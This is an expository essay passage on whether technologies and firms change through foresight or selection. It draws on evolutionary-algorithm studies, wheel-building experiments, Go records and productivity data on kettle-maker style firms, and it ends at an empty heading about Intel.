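Engineers who build evolutionary algorithms can choose whether acquired traits are inherited, so they have been able to compare Lamarck's arrangement with Baldwin's. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions to a problem, make altered copies and retain the best. Many also use local search, which improves each candidate in small steps. A Lamarckian algorithm then replaces the original candidate with the improved one, while a Baldwinian algorithm keeps the original but gives it the improved version's score.

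The Lamarckian version can do worse than the Baldwinian one, even though it keeps the improvements that learning finds. The computer scientists Whitley, Gordon and Mathias showed this in 1994, using strings of only four binary digits, an infinitely large population and a one-step local search. On some problems, the Lamarckian algorithm got stuck at the same second-best solution as an algorithm without learning, while the Baldwinian algorithm found the best one. Other comparisons suggested that the Lamarckian version is usually faster on easy problems and the Baldwinian version more reliable on difficult ones.

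Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, analysed a problem that shows the reason. For illustration, suppose a kettle with an old lid, hinge and spout scores 2. Replacing one part gives a score of 1, replacing two gives 0, and replacing all three gives 3. The local search changes one part at a time and takes the best improvement available.

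- Without local search, a firm has to change all three parts at once.
- A Lamarckian firm that changes only the lid finds that its best improvement is to put the old lid back, so it ends up where it started. It has to change two parts at once, after which the local search finds the third.
- A Baldwinian firm that changes only the lid also works out that going back would give a score of 2. But it credits the prototype with that 2 and keeps it as it is. Since the prototype now looks no worse than the old kettle, the firm can go on to change the hinge, and the local search then finds the spout.

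The Baldwinian firm gets there by single changes. For a string of n digits in blocks of three, the number of rounds grows in proportion to n⁴ without local search, n³ for the Lamarckian algorithm and n² for the Baldwinian one. These figures favor the Baldwinian algorithm because they don't count the evaluations used in local search. If each step of local search takes n evaluations, all three are equal for blocks of three, and the Baldwinian algorithm is the slowest for blocks of two and the fastest for blocks of four or more.

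Benito and colleagues also ran the algorithms on two standard puzzles. The first resembles picking the largest possible group of party guests who are all strangers to one another. On networks of 700 to 1,200 guests with random acquaintances, the Baldwinian algorithm found groups of 42.1 on average, the Lamarckian one 37.8, and the one without local search 30.7. A program built specially for this puzzle found 45.6. The second puzzle resembles dividing guests between two rooms to separate as many pairs of acquaintances as possible, and the Lamarckian and Baldwinian algorithms practically tied on it. Each algorithm could evaluate 40,000 candidates, however long its local search took, which somewhat favored the two that used local search.

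### Inheriting yesterday's answer

Lamarckian inheritance is riskier when the problem changes, because offspring inherit what their parents learned about the old problem. In *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments*, Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) had neural networks learn to tell food from poison and varied how much of the parents' learning passed to their offspring. When food could turn into poison and back, the networks that inherited less behaved more stably and adapted better.

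Research on simulated robots seemed to contradict this. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2024) compared robots that inherited what their parents had learned with robots that did not. Those that inherited it adapted faster when the ground changed from flat to rugged.

De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (May 2026) offer an explanation in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*. They evolved the bodies of soft robots that had to travel as far as possible. Each robot had 50 attempts to learn to control its body. In the Lamarckian version, it began with the best controls its parent had learned. In the other version, which they call Darwinian and Benito and colleagues call Baldwinian, it began with a slightly altered copy of the controls its parent was born with. They ran each setting 20 times, with 100 generations of 100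 robots.

On rugged ground that changed between generations, the Lamarckian robots, which inherited learned skills, did better than the others however much the ground changed, because a way of walking that copes with one set of bumps mostly copes with another. When the required direction switched between left and right every generation, they did worse, because they had inherited skills for walking in the wrong direction. De Bruin and colleagues then gave the robots an additional input that indicated the required direction. The Lamarckian robots again did better, and after a few generations they inherited controls that worked in both directions. The input did not help the other robots. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that inheriting learned skills is a disadvantage only when the environment's demands conflict and the robot can't detect which demand applies.

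The switching was perfectly regular, so a robot could also have avoided the problem by inheriting its grandparent's controls. The Lamarckian robots did badly because they kept only the most recent lesson. All of this evidence comes from simulations, mostly simple ones. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), which tests the Baldwin effect in chess-playing networks, criticizes earlier computational demonstrations for staying in "toy domains".

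### Firms can copy what others learn

Baldwin knew that humans don't have to wait for instincts to evolve. He called imitation and teaching "social heredity", and thought it matters more in humans than inborn heredity. Firms depend even less on inborn heredity, because they can write a discovery down and use it the next day.

Lamarckian algorithms are easy to build because what they learn has the same form as what they pass on, so an improved string of digits can be copied directly. Hinton and Nowlan, like Hodgson and Knudsen, argued that Lamarckian inheritance would be much harder in organisms because something would have to work out which genes to change. Kettle plants fall somewhere in between, since a manual holds only part of what their operators know.

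So the Baldwin effect should matter most for things that firms can't easily copy or change, such as their machines, locations and owners. In the earlier example, kettle maker A earns £3 a kettle and grows by 10% a year, while kettle maker B earns £1 and grows by 3.3%. Suppose B earns less because its press is old. If B's operators learn to work it so well that B earns £2.50 a kettle, B will grow by 8.3% a year, and after five years A will make 52% of the kettles instead of 58%. The operators' skill hides most of the difference between the presses. It also makes B less likely to replace its press, and when the operators retire, the difference will reappear.

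Learning can also expose a difference between firms. Suppose two firms each earn £1 a kettle, but only one has a press with an adjustable temperature. Until somebody discovers a better temperature, the press gives that firm no advantage in the market. If its engineers find a setting that saves £1.50 a kettle, it will grow by 8.3% a year while its rival grows by 3.3%, and after five years it will have 56% of their joint output.

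Copying can speed selection up or slow it down. If the rival's old press can also run at the better temperature, the rival copies the setting, both firms earn £2.50 and the difference in growth disappears. If the setting works only on adjustable presses, copying spreads it among all the firms that own one, and they outgrow the firms that don't. The condition that Paenke and colleagues found for genes therefore seems to apply to copying between firms too, provided that one asks who can use the copied practice as well as who discovered it.

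The results about what to inherit apply less neatly to firms. A firm in a market where tastes reverse from year to year would do well to keep its old drawings and pay for market research, which is the equivalent of the robots' extra input. But a Baldwinian algorithm can keep an unfinished candidate and score it as though it were finished, whereas customers judge the product in the shop. If a kettle has a new lid and an old hinge that doesn't fit it, the firm has to keep that prototype off the market and find somebody who can tell what it might become.

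## How well do inventors foresee what will work?

People who judge an unfinished prototype are guessing how it will turn out, and Mesoudi's examples of lucky inventions do not show how often such guesses are wrong. Experimenters have since tried to find out by giving people an object to improve and checking whether they understood it.

### A wheel on a track

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could set at any of 12 distances from the hub. Two properties determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the hub make it easier to spin, and a centre of mass above and ahead of the axle gives it a better start.

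The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five trials, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the last two wheels the previous student had built, with their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so students had a reason to finish with good wheels. After the trials, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

On their last trial, the first students in the chains averaged about 124 metres an hour, or 29 seconds for the track. The fifth students averaged about 146, closing roughly 70% of the gap to the fastest possible wheel, which would have reached about 154. Scores on the prediction test barely changed, with the first students getting 4.6 out of 10 answers right and the fifth getting 4.5. Guessing would have given 3.3.

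Derex and colleagues took this as support for the "cultural niche" hypothesis, which holds that populations build up good tools by keeping small improvements that nobody fully understands. The rival "cognitive niche" hypothesis attributes good tools mainly to people's ability to reason about causes.

The result doesn't mean that the students' changes were blind. Most of their wheels had the centre of mass either at the hub or in the upper right quadrant, where it helps. Olivier Morin, who studies how culture spreads, objected in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques." Derex and colleagues agreed that the students' intuitions had probably sped up the improvement. So the experiment shows that a design can improve while understanding stays the same, but a modest, constant amount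 of understanding may still have been responsible for much of the gain.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of the wheel for their successor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 got a theory about how close the weights should be to the hub, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 6 got both, and 18 got something irrelevant. The wheels in these chains improved no faster than those in the other chains. Students who inherited the theory about closeness built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about that property and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students with the other theory showed the opposite pattern. Inheriting a theory directed students' search but also narrowed it. With two properties the gain and the loss cancelled out, but Derex and colleagues expected a one-sided theory to do more harm with something like a bow, where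 many properties matter.

### Did the wheel builders understand?

A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak thought the prediction test was at fault. In their account of the dispute, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they point out that students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", but "no difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer was right about equally often would have chosen "no difference" a third of the time, and so could not have scored above 6.7 out of 10.

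This explains low scores better than flat ones, since every student in the chain saw the option. But when scores are squeezed into a narrow range, a small rise is harder to see. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. In their chains, understanding rose along with speed. In a later experiment, described in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The wheels still improved, understanding rose again, and the solutions gradually became more alike. This resembles Sperber's account, in which people reshape what they learn in similar ways, except that here they converged on something useful.

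Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the task a third time, with 90 people at the University of Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Each person wrote a short theory for the next, and the researchers marked each theory from 0 to 4. The marks rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four positions in the chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the Lille prediction test were related to neither theory marks nor wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of them.

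Their own measure has problems too. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read their predecessor's theory, so the marks could have risen because people copied it and added to it. The researchers also left the fifth position out of the trend because the marks fell there. They suggest that the last people in the chains made less effort because they knew nobody would read what they wrote. That is plausible, but then the marks measure effort as well as understanding.

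Even a perfect test would leave the direction of influence unclear, because better wheels might produce better understanding. Someone who inherits a fast wheel has a good example to learn from. Högberg and colleagues report that the Lyon participants did learn from reproducing a predecessor's wheel, and that people who worked alone also came to understand the wheel better by practising. An experimenter has to remove understanding to find out what it contributes.

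### Taking the causes away

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, did this with 900 people recruited online. They used chains of five again, and paid up to 40 pence a trial. There were three versions of the task:

- Some participants saw a wheel on the screen, set its weights and watched it roll.
- Others saw four sliders, with no mention of a wheel. Each setting earned what the corresponding wheel would have earned, so they could discover the same patterns by trial.
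- The rest saw the same sliders, but a computer had assigned the payoffs to the settings at random. A setting always paid the same amount, but its payoff gave no clue to what any other setting would pay.

In the random version, a better-than-average setting could only be a lucky find, so variation was blind by construction. Participants could still repeat a lucky setting on their last two trials and so hand it on. The average payoff rose from one participant to the next in all three versions, and in both of the experiments that Saral and colleagues ran:

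| Version | Gain per participant, first experiment | Gain per participant, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's payoffs | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders with random payoffs | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

These figures are uncertain enough that the rates may all be the same, but earnings differed. In the first experiment, slider users whose payoffs followed a pattern earned about 11 pence more per trial than those with random payoffs, and they had this advantage from the start.

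Much of that advantage was accidental, because people like symmetrical settings and these happened to do well in the first experiment. Wheels with their weights at equal distances always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, while the others earned 8.4 pence because many of them didn't roll at all. So Saral and colleagues ran the second experiment with one weight twice as heavy as the others, and paid people for the *slowest* wheel that still got down the track. Symmetry then no longer helped, and the advantage shrank to about 4 pence.

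Over the four handovers in a chain, the blind version also gained about 4 pence (4 × 0.97), so in the second experiment, being able to find the pattern added about as much as four rounds of keeping lucky finds. In the kettle maker's redesign, the designers' knowledge contributed 50 of the 60 pence, but those numbers were invented. The split here is closer to half and half, though it would presumably change with longer chains or more than one person in each position.

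The same experiments directly test whether variation is directed. In the first, which rewarded fast wheels, people who saw a wheel often began by putting its centre of mass at the upper right. In the second, which rewarded slow wheels, they tended to put it at the upper left. Their first guesses, made before any feedback, depended on what would be useful. Slider users, who didn't know they were adjusting a wheel, mostly started with symmetrical settings in both experiments.

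People who saw the wheel earned no more than the slider users with the same payoffs. By the end, the slider users' settings were in the same quadrants as the wheel users'. A few trials with feedback had guided the slider users about as well as intuitions about rolling objects had guided the wheel users.

In the second experiment, having a pattern to find helped mostly in the first three positions of the chain, and then payoffs levelled off. The slowest wheels that roll are very similar to wheels that don't roll, so people who knew roughly where to look often went slightly too far and earned nothing. Saral and colleagues had predicted that causal reasoning would make payoffs rise faster from one participant to the next. Payoffs started higher, but there was no clear difference in how fast they rose.

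### Bows and polar explorers

Students who see a wheel for 20 minutes are a poor guide to craftsmen who have made the same object all their lives. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, depend on bows for hunting, and Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked skilled Hadza bow makers about the trade-offs in bow design. Harris was interested in the role of causal knowledge in making such things, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). Bows are hard to reason about because their properties affect one another. For example, Saral and colleagues describe a change to the string that makes the arrow faster but adds so much vibration that the bow gets worse.

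Harris, Boyd and Wood compared the Hadza bow makers' answers with the findings of engineers and experimenters, and found that the bow makers only partly understood the trade-offs. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* quotes Boyd's conclusion that complex technologies can evolve "with only partial causal understanding". Harris added that the Hadza were more likely to have causal knowledge of some features of their equipment than of others, so both hypotheses could be partly right.

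An interview may underestimate what a bow maker knows, since much skill is tacit. The bow makers interviewed also inherited a good design, and the ancestors who first improved it could have understood it better or worse than they do.

In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which spent two winters trapped in the ice, the second at King William Island. Everybody died, from starvation, scurvy and other causes, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The explorers were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out how to live there, but nobody had taught them how to make toggle harpoons, snow houses or caribou-skin clothing. The case illustrates the limits of reasoning alone, though more than a hundred men arriving together might have struggled to feed themselves even with the right harpoons.

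Nobody in this debate thinks people could reinvent such toolkits from scratch. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, accept that people reason in complex ways, but object that Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud neglect the time and energy it would take to acquire skills without learning from others. Their objection fits their earlier experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), in which people and learning programs built virtual objects. Reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any individual could in the same time, and did best when they were large and only partly connected.

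### Opening moves in Go

Records of professional Go games show the choices of experts over many decades, with dates, names and results, which studies of chains of students can't provide. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. In *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior*, Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath used about sixty years of these records to study how players choose their opening moves.

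Because the players in each game are identified, researchers can compare a player's choice with her own record and everyone else's. Suppose a player has usually won with one opening, but other professionals have recently been losing with it. She is relying on her own experience if she keeps playing it, and probably learning from the others if she drops it. With thousands of games, researchers can use a statistical model to estimate how much weight players give to each source of information.

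Beheim and colleagues found a mixture of individual and social learning. Players differed greatly in how much they responded to what the rest of the profession knew, and this also varied with age and nationality. The records can't fully rule out that several players independently found the same fault in an opening, which would look like copying.

Beheim and colleagues describe an arms race in which a player introduced an opening, others copied it, and it declined as players found replies. This limits foresight in a way that doesn't apply to the wheel, whose physics is the same for the fifth student as for the first. An opening becomes less valuable as rivals prepare for it, so a player can judge quite well whether it will work in next week's game and still have little idea whether it will work in five years.

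DeepMind's AlphaGo beat two of the world's leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to estimate the quality of more than five million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Human play improved markedly after programs overtook the best players. Professionals also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became associated with better play.

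The programs could have helped players by giving them good moves to memorise or by teaching them to judge positions better. A rise in the average quality of moves doesn't show which happened. A program also scored the moves, so a player who copied a program's moves would score well whether or not she knew why they were good. Either way, the new moves were directed, but some of the foresight behind them came from the program.

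Players' access to information about one another's games had also changed before AI. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, follows openings through more than four centuries and relates shifts in strategy to changes in skilled players' "infostructure", the arrangements through which they get information. A comparison of play just before and just after AlphaGo can't separate the effect of the AI programs' moves from the effects of other changes in how players studied at the time.

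### How fast do artefacts change?

If human foresight makes variation much better than random, one might expect artefacts to change faster than animals. In 2012 the archaeologist Charles Perreault measured how quickly the dimensions of pots, projectile points and houses had changed in 573 cases from the archaeological record, mostly from North America in the last 12,000 years or so. He compared these rates with the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich's measurements of fossil jaws, teeth and thigh bones. Boyd and colleagues report that the artefacts changed about 50 times as fast per generation.

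The comparison has to allow for how long each change took. Gingerich had found that measured rates fall as the interval gets longer, and Perreault found the same for artefacts. One reason is that changes cancel out. If potters widen their pots from 20 to 22 centimetres in ten years and narrow them again in the next ten, the change is 10% over the first decade and zero over both. Even when changes are random, the net change grows only with the square root of time, so the rate over 100 years is about a tenth of the rate over one. Comparing a decade of pottery with a million years of thigh bones would therefore make culture seem to change faster than biology even if it didn't. Perreault's factor of 50 remains after allowing for this.

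In 2020, Ben Lambert and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, medical papers and cars had changed at rates comparable to those of many animal populations. They thought that much of modern culture is subject to forces that keep a trait near a preferred value, or move it slowly as that value changes.

The two findings are compatible because Perreault's animals were fossil lineages, whereas Lambert and colleagues used living populations that biologists had followed over much shorter periods. The result also depends on whether change is measured per year or per generation. Suppose that the width of pots and the length of a vole's jaw both change by 5% in 25 years. If voles breed once a year and a human generation is 25 years, the pots have changed by 5% per generation and the voles by 0.2%, although their yearly rates are the same.

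Rapid cultural change is weak evidence that inventors foresee what will work. Culture can change quickly because people copy one another many times in a lifetime, or because fashions go back and forth without anything getting better. In Saral and colleagues' second experiment, payoffs rose as fast in the chains with random payoffs as in those where reasoning could help.

### Near and distant effects

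Boyd and colleagues describe how slowly the axe improved in North America. The axes that European traders brought there in the seventeenth century had heads that were light and rounded at the back, which made them hard to swing accurately and nearly useless for hammering in wedges. During the next century, American blacksmiths developed a head with a heavy, flat back, which is now the standard form. Any user could have felt the fault and guessed the remedy, but the new form still took at least a hundred years to arise and spread. Evidently, foreseeing that a change would help wasn't enough to make it common.

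Ships' rudders are a more complicated case. Medieval Mediterranean ships steered with large paddles mounted at the sides, and these became unmanageable as ships grew. One late thirteenth-century paddle was 18 metres long and weighed 11 tonnes. Shipbuilders in the Baltic instead hung a rudder from the stern, on iron hinges that they may have borrowed from castle and cathedral doors. This solved the mounting problem but put the rudder in the turbulent water behind the hull, where it turned the ship less well. Over the following centuries, shipbuilders added masts so that the sails could help with steering, straightened the sternpost and streamlined the stern.

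The Baltic shipbuilders could see that hinges would hold a rudder. They probably didn't foresee the centuries of changes to masts and hulls that would make it work properly, though they may have known that their ships would be harder to handle and accepted that. Boyd and colleagues chose these examples to show that technology evolves gradually, so we can't infer from them how often inventions have worked the first time.

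Together with the experiments, they suggest that people are fairly good at guessing which way to change a single feature when they can see that it matters. People are much worse at predicting how several changes will interact, or how far to go once a design is already good. There is less evidence on how well they foresee effects many years ahead. The wheel experiments lasted less than an hour, and nobody asked the Hadza or the Go players for long-range forecasts.

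The limits on inventors' foresight aren't fixed. Saral and colleagues used the equations for their wheel's motion to calculate the payoff of all 20,736 settings. Anyone with those equations and a computer could have picked the best wheel on the first trial, without building on predecessors' attempts. A kettle maker might likewise calculate the best temperature for pressing a lid, but it has no equations for what customers will want once its rivals have changed their lids too.

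## Do industries change because firms adapt or because firms are replaced?

A kettle maker that knows exactly which kettle customers want may still fail to make it, because its presses, contracts and operators' habits suit the old model, and the managers in charge of that model have reasons to defend it. If most established firms are stuck like this, foresight matters mainly to people starting new firms, and an industry changes as new firms replace old ones.

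The case for replacement goes back to 1977, when the sociologists Hannan and Freeman, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, proposed studying organisations with models of competition and selection in whole populations. Most researchers at the time assumed that organisations adapt to their surroundings, but Hannan and Freeman thought the pressures against change were too strong for adaptation to explain much.

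### Why selection may favour firms that don't change

In 1984 they went further and argued that selection produces this inertia. Organisations survive partly because people can depend on them. *Organizational Ecology*, a teaching summary of the argument, emphasises reliability and accountability. Reliability means delivering on time and at a predictable quality, and accountability means being able to document and reconstruct how the organisation reached its decisions. An organisation has these qualities only if its structure stays much the same from month to month, and the procedures that keep it the same also make it hard to change.

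Kelly and Amburgey (1991) outline the rest of the theory, in which inertia grows with an organisation's age and size and makes attempts to change its core less likely. Those attempts raise the risk of failure. The core includes the organisation's goals, its basic technology and the markets it serves. A kettle maker can loosen a lid without changing any of these, but switching from stovetop kettles to electric ones would change most of them.

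Whether inertia helps a firm survive depends on how well managers foresee the results of a change. Suppose a kettle maker that leaves its core structure alone has a 5% chance of failing each year, so 60% of such firms survive for ten years. A firm that reorganises has a 20% chance of failing in the first year. After that, its yearly risk is 2% if the new structure suits the market and 8% if it doesn't. If managers choose a suitable structure half the time, 52% of the reorganising firms survive for ten years, and selection favours the inert ones. If managers choose well nine times out of ten, 64% survive, and selection favours change. The two kinds of firm survive equally often when managers choose well about three times in four.

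The theory requires big changes to be risky and their results to be hard to predict, but it doesn't require managers to be foolish. Those requirements seem plausible, given how badly people predict the effects of several changes at once.

### Splitting an industry's improvement into parts

Economists have measured how much industries gain from replacing firms, usually by looking at productivity. Here is an invented industry of four kettle makers, observed ten years apart:

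| Firm | Share of hours worked, start | Kettles per hour, start | Share of hours worked, end | Kettles per hour, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 40% | 12 | 50% | 14 |
| Baker | 40% | 10 | 30% | 10 |
| Carter | 20% | 6 | closed | closed |
| Dunn | not founded | not founded | 20% | 10 |

The industry's average rises from 10 kettles an hour to 12. A common formula divides the gain of 2 into five parts:

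- *Within firms.* Able makes 2 more kettles an hour, which counts for 0.8 at its original share of 40%. Baker hasn't improved.
- *Between firms.* Able was 2 above the original average and gained 10 points of share, which adds 0.2. Baker was exactly average, so its loss of share makes no difference.
- *Cross term.* Able's 10 extra points of share also benefit from its 2 extra kettles, which adds another 0.2.
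- *Entry.* Dunn only matches the original average, so it adds nothing.
- *Exit.* Carter was 4 below the average and had 20% of the hours, so its closure adds 0.8.

It isn't obvious where the cross term belongs, because it arises only when a firm's productivity and its share both change. It is positive if the firm improves and grows, as Able did, and negative if the firm improves but shrinks. A second formula uses the average of the starting and final figures throughout, which assigns half the cross term to change within firms and half to shifts between them. It gives 0.9 within firms, 0.3 between firms, −0.2 for entry and 1.0 for exit. Dunn's entry now makes a negative contribution because its 10 kettles an hour are below 11, the average of the industry's productivity at the two dates. Entry and exit together come to 0.8 with either formula.

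### What the industry data show

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied both formulas to American manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987. They measured multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and materials together, and which grew by about 10% in the average industry. The parts were:

| Source of the gain | First formula | Second formula |
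|---|---|---|
| Within continuing plants | 48% | 65% |
| Between continuing plants | −8% | 10% |
| Cross term | 34% | none |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

Nearly all of the difference between the columns comes from splitting the cross term. The Price equation would assign the whole term to change within plants, which would make that share 82%. Depending on the formula, then, surviving plants' own improvement explains half of the gain or four fifths of it. The quarter that came from replacing plants hardly depends on the formula.

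The results also depend on how productivity is measured. When Foster and colleagues used output per hour and weighted plants by their hours, the first formula gave 77% for change within plants, and the cross term became negative. Errors in the records could produce this. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 kettles in 100 hours in both years but reports 125 hours in the first. Its productivity seems to rise from 8 to 10 kettles an hour while its share of hours seems to fall, so the first formula counts learning that never happened. The second formula is less sensitive to such errors.

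The negative cross term can also be real. During the 1980s, many American steel mills cut staff heavily while becoming more productive. In steel, change within plants accounted for 93% of the growth in output per hour, and the cross term was −23%. A firm that learns to make the same steel with fewer people loses share of employment, although it may be gaining customers.

The contribution of change within plants also varies with the business cycle. By the second formula, it accounted for about 80% of multifactor productivity growth in booms but only about half in slumps, when less productive plants shrink or close. The length of the period studied matters even more. Over a single year, closing plants accounted for about 2% of American manufacturing employment and new plants for about 1%, compared with 28% and 26% over ten years. A study that compares consecutive years will therefore find little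 replacement even in an industry that replaces a quarter of its plants in a decade.

These figures are for plants, and a firm can own several. If a kettle maker closes its worst plant and opens a better one, Foster and colleagues' method records an exit and an entry. Hannan and Freeman would have to call the same change adaptation by a surviving firm.

Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied firms instead. They applied a version of the second formula to records of about 36,000 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly for 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts of employment between firms contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. Productivity changes within firms contributed nearly all the rest.

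Dosi and colleagues left out entry and exit because they couldn't tell a firm that had closed from one whose records were missing, which makes selection seem even less important in their study than in the American plant data. In Foster and colleagues' closest equivalent, output per worker weighted by employment, 69% of the gain came from within plants, 1% from shifts between them and 30% from entry and exit. In both studies, surviving producers improved mostly by changing how they worked, and hardly at all because the better ones took share from the worse. In the American data, replacement accounted for a quarter to a third of the gain over a decade.

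Neither result refutes Hannan and Freeman, because a firm can become 2% more efficient every year while its goals, technology and markets stay the same, and that gain would count as change within the firm in the formulas. The results do count against the stronger claim that industries have to improve by replacing firms because established firms can't improve much.

### Better firms often don't grow

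Shifts between firms can be large because firms differ widely in productivity. In the average British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the mean produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it.

Dosi and colleagues checked whether more productive firms grew faster. Productivity explained only between 14% (in Britain) and 19% (in France) of the differences in sales growth, and almost all of that came from *changes* in productivity. Firms that were improving relative to their rivals tended to grow, while firms that were already more productive did not grow noticeably faster. Even this may overstate how much the market rewards efficiency, because a sudden rise in orders increases a firm's sales and, if it hires nobody, its output per worker in the same year. Dosi and colleagues found that growth didn't predict later productivity, but their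 test doesn't rule out an effect within a year.

The contribution of shifts between firms to productivity growth did not stand out in the United States or Britain, although people often think of them as more competitive than France and Germany. No particular industry stood out either. These shifts contributed 57% of productivity growth in French textiles, but their contribution in textiles elsewhere was negative. In computers and electronics, they contributed 51% in Britain and −3% in Germany.

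*Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi, Dosi and co-authors, 2010), an earlier study of French and Italian firms, found that more efficient firms had persistently higher profits, but that neither productivity nor profitability had much to do with growth. In Winter and Nelson's theory, profitable firms invest and expand, but the owners of many real firms apparently take the profits without expanding, as at the kettle maker whose managers wanted a quiet life.

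Selection might also be slow rather than weak. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that founding and failure take time, so an industry observed at one moment may not yet show where selection is taking it. Seven years of data could miss a process that takes thirty. But an advantage that hardly affects growth in a typical year won't have much effect over thirty years either, unless it works by keeping firms alive, an effect Dosi and colleagues couldn't observe.

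### Free advice for Indian weavers

Industry-wide data can't show why a badly run firm stays badly run. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues studied this by giving free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and comparing them with similar control plants. Because the plants were chosen at random, the difference between the groups can't be due to better firms seeking advice.

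Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. Within three years, the firms that received the consulting had opened more plants.

This is hard to explain with an ordinary theory of competition. If a firm could gain 17% by copying known methods, it should already have done so, or a rival that had should have driven it out. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main reason firms hadn't copied these methods was lack of information. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes two forms of this problem in its summary *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, though it calls the evidence speculative. Firms knew about common practices, such as recording defects and machine downtime, but didn't believe these would raise profits. They had often never heard of less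 common practices, such as daily factory meetings.

There were other reasons why rivals didn't drive out the badly managed firms. Members of the owning family held every senior post in every firm in the sample, so a firm could grow only if the family had enough men to run it. According to the International Growth Centre (2011), the owner of one of the best-managed firms said he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers". New firms found it hard to raise money, and heavy tariffs kept out imports. The market therefore favored well-managed firms whose owners had many male relatives, more than well-managed firms in general.

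*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisits the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants that had received the consulting had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but a large gap in practices remained between them and the control plants. Firms most often blamed the losses on managers leaving and directors lacking time. Many practices had spread between plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

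That fits what Hodgson and Knudsen said about tacit skill, since a firm can move a manager to another of its plants, but a rival can only hear about the skill secondhand. It also partly fits Hannan and Freeman's account. The firms changed when somebody showed them how, but they slid halfway back when the people responsible left.

The experiment also shows a weakness in the formulas. If a firm learned better methods and then opened a new plant, plant-level data would record the plant as entry. The formulas would then count the gain as replacement, even though it began with learning in an existing firm.

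### Searching with a simplified picture

Managers who don't believe that recording defects is worthwhile are relying on an incomplete picture of their business. In 2000, the strategy researchers Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal published a model of how such a picture affects a firm's search. The firm faces many choices, and the payoff of each depends on the others. Its managers' picture includes only some of these choices. For each option they can see, the picture gives the average payoff over all combinations of the choices they can't see. The managers choose the option that looks best, and the firm then improves the remaining choices by trial and error.

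Suppose a kettle maker can sell premium or cheap kettles, in steel or plastic, through shops or online. The yearly profits, in millions of pounds, are:

| | Plastic, online | Plastic, shops | Steel, online | Steel, shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Cheap | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Managers who think only about price see an average of 6.5 for premium kettles and 4 for cheap ones. They choose premium and, changing one thing at a time, reach 8 in at most two steps. A firm that started at random would earn 5.25 on average at first and might spend years with designs that earn 2. Thinking only about price, though crude, saves the managers a lot of trial and error. But if they never question their choice of premium, they will never find the cheap kettle that earns 9.

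In Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations, a firm's crude picture of its choices was a powerful guide to where to start, and it usefully narrowed the search that followed. A firm could also adapt by adopting a different picture, which drew its attention to choices it had been ignoring, but it might then lose what it had learned from experience under the old one.

If ten kettle makers share the picture that premium kettles are best, they will improve together and all end up at 8. Their variation is directed and their change is mostly transformational, but competition can't favour the cheap steel kettle because nobody makes it. Finding it would take a newcomer with a different picture, or with none. Entry may therefore matter more than its share of productivity growth over one decade suggests.

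### How Intel left the memory business

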